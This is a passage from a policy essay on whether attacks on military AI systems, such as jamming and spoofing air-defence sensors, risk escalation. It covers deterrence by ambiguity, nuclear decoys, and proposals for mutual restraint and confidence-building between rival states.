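Kunertova argues that military AI isn't escalatory in itself. She says governments base their response on the target, the physical damage and the casualties, much more than on whether the attack involved AI. She also argues that AI systems aren't vulnerable in fundamentally new ways compared with other computer systems, although interference can have worse consequences once an army depends on AI.

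Part of her evidence comes from a closed workshop in Washington, where policy experts and scholars considered an imaginary attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones. They ranked seven possible responses from what seemed least escalatory to most. Diplomacy and electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing, tended to come first, often together. Conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers came next. The participants saw economic sanctions as a slower tool. They considered a nuclear explosion designed to destroy electronics the most escalatory choice and agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

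There are good reasons for this ranking. Jamming can be reversible and need not kill anyone, whereas a missile strike on a radar station probably would. Kunertova also cites research suggesting that cyberattacks can restrain escalation and that attacks on large drones are less likely to escalate than attacks on crewed aircraft. A government that refused to interfere with sensors might have to use bombs instead.

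But if governments respond according to an attack's effects, they should also respond strongly when a deceived battery shoots down an airliner. Kunertova's principle is reassuring about the usual results of jamming, but it gives no estimate of how often the rare, lethal ones would occur.

The workshop's scenario also made electronic warfare look particularly good. The drones were already attacking, so jamming them was defensive, unlike secretly corrupting a rival's early-warning system in peacetime. The participants were also ranking NATO's options, so we can't infer from their preferences how a Russian commander would react to losing a radar picture.

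Kunertova warns that jamming and spoofing can make platforms with several sensors react wrongly. Losing a real-time picture during a crisis also makes it harder to know what happened and who was responsible, which raises the risk of inadvertent escalation. Kunertova adds that if a unit can't operate without its AI, a successful attack on that AI may justify a stronger response than the usual exchange of cyberattacks.

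She also warns that interference is hard to distinguish from malfunction. This can help an attacker, because a victim who blames a software fault has no reason to retaliate. But once governments expect attacks on their sensors, they may also mistake an ordinary radar failure during a crisis for the start of an air raid and blame an innocent country.

The case for electronic attack is therefore strong against drones in an existing battle, but much weaker against systems that warn a nuclear power of attack or can fire on their own near civilians.

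### Uncertainty as a deterrent

The owner of an air-defence system might want attackers to find it unpredictable. In the worked example, an attacker who is sure that the chance of violence is 0.1% expects to gain 6.8 units, but he expects to lose 3.1 units if he can't rule out a 10% chance. An owner who keeps the attacker uncertain may therefore prevent the attack without changing the system.

The economist Thomas Schelling described a related idea, the "threat that leaves something to chance," in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A country can't easily convince others that it would choose a nuclear war that would destroy it. It can more credibly take a step that raises the risk of a war nobody chooses, such as sending troops into a tense area where a skirmish could escalate. A weapon that might fire when jammed creates this kind of risk. An attacker can't dismiss the threat as a bluff,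 because the owner never has to decide to carry it out.

Kunertova's advice to "deter by ambiguity" is more cautious. She wants NATO to hide the inner workings of its sensitive AI systems so that an adversary can't work out what an attack would lead to. NATO would warn that deliberate interference could have serious consequences, without specifying them. It would also keep the ability to tell an attack from a fault. Under this policy, the owner can know how the system responds even though the attacker doesn't.

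Real unpredictability is a poor substitute for secrecy. If one system has a 10% chance of violence when deceived and another has a 0.1% chance, the first would have to deter more than 99% of attacks to cause fewer violent incidents than the second. It can't deter people who don't know about the danger, and it may fire because of a storm or a software fault. The forces nearby may be the owner's own, as they were in 2003.

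Secrecy also has a drawback, because a government that has hidden how its system works will find it harder to prove, after an accidental shooting, that nobody ordered the shot. To be believed, it might have to reveal how the system works.

Edward Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that AI can help countries deceive those searching for their nuclear forces as well as help the searchers, so these forces may remain hard to find. Some strategists fear that AI will find the submarines and mobile missiles that countries rely on for retaliation, which would make a surprise first strike more tempting. A country that trusts its decoys and camouflage to protect its missiles has less reason to launch them early, which fits Horowitz's point about confidence.

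The risk of escalation therefore depends partly on the purpose of a deception. Hiding one's own retaliatory missiles can calm a crisis, but corrupting a rival's attack warnings gives the rival a reason to fear an attack. Even decoys could be dangerous if they worked too well, because a country that counted 20 decoys as real launchers might believe it had found the whole enemy force and could destroy it in one strike.

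### Promises of restraint and how to check them

Hoffman and Kim's CSET brief recommends that the United States commit to restraint in operations that target AI systems "where there are significant escalation risks," and encourage China to take similar precautions. This wording leaves the attacker to decide which operations are too risky, and the attacker may be unable to estimate the risks. A clearer promise would name the systems it covers, such as those that warn of nuclear attack and weapons that can fire without a person's approval.

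However, if a promise protected every sensor connected to an automatic weapon, a country could protect an ordinary radar by putting a gun beside it. Limiting the promise to nuclear warning and command systems would be safer, because a country can't build more of those as cheaply.

A ban on developing these attacks would rest almost entirely on trust, because compliance would be hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a team in an office is looking for ways to deceive a neural network. A country also wouldn't let inspectors examine its warning software, because they might learn how to attack it.

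Some violations would be easier to detect than others. A jammer gives off a signal that the victim can often locate, and a decoy or an adversarial patch leaves a physical object behind. Altered data may leave no clear trace, and the victim may blame a fault. A promise not to jam early-warning radars would therefore be easier to enforce than a promise not to tamper with their software, even though tampering may be more alarming when somebody discovers it.

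Rivals can also agree to share information. CNAS recommends confidence-building measures, steps that countries take to build trust and prevent unwanted war. Its Cold War examples include the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. In The Forge, Arif suggests that hostile countries could tell each other promptly when a system behaves abnormally.

If a government announces that a battery has malfunctioned and that it has switched off the radar, its rival can check the second claim by detecting whether the radar has stopped transmitting. But the announcement also tells an attacker that the attack worked, so governments would probably make such announcements after a shooting that everyone had noticed and keep quiet about smaller failures that might have given a warning.

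A country can take other precautions without an agreement, because they reduce its own risk even if its rival cheats. Hoffman and Kim suggest leaving judgements about an enemy's intentions to people and involving senior decision-makers in testing the AI they will rely on. After the Patriot shootings, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and, as Hawley reports, training them on confusing scenarios with surprises. A government could also refuse to approve an operation against an armed system until someone had shown how that system was likely to respond.

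One common recommendation may work against these precautions. Kunertova advises NATO to agree in advance on what would trigger a response and to give commanders the authority to act, so that it avoids paralysis when time is short. Clear triggers could prevent an overreaction to harmless jamming, but advance authority gives fewer people a chance to question a false picture before someone uses force. NATO could reduce this danger by granting the authority only for defensive steps, or by requiring confirmation from a second, independent source.

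CNAS notes that restraint has frequently collapsed under the pressures of war, even when both sides wanted it. A promise to leave early-warning systems alone would therefore be most reliable in a crisis, before either side has fired.
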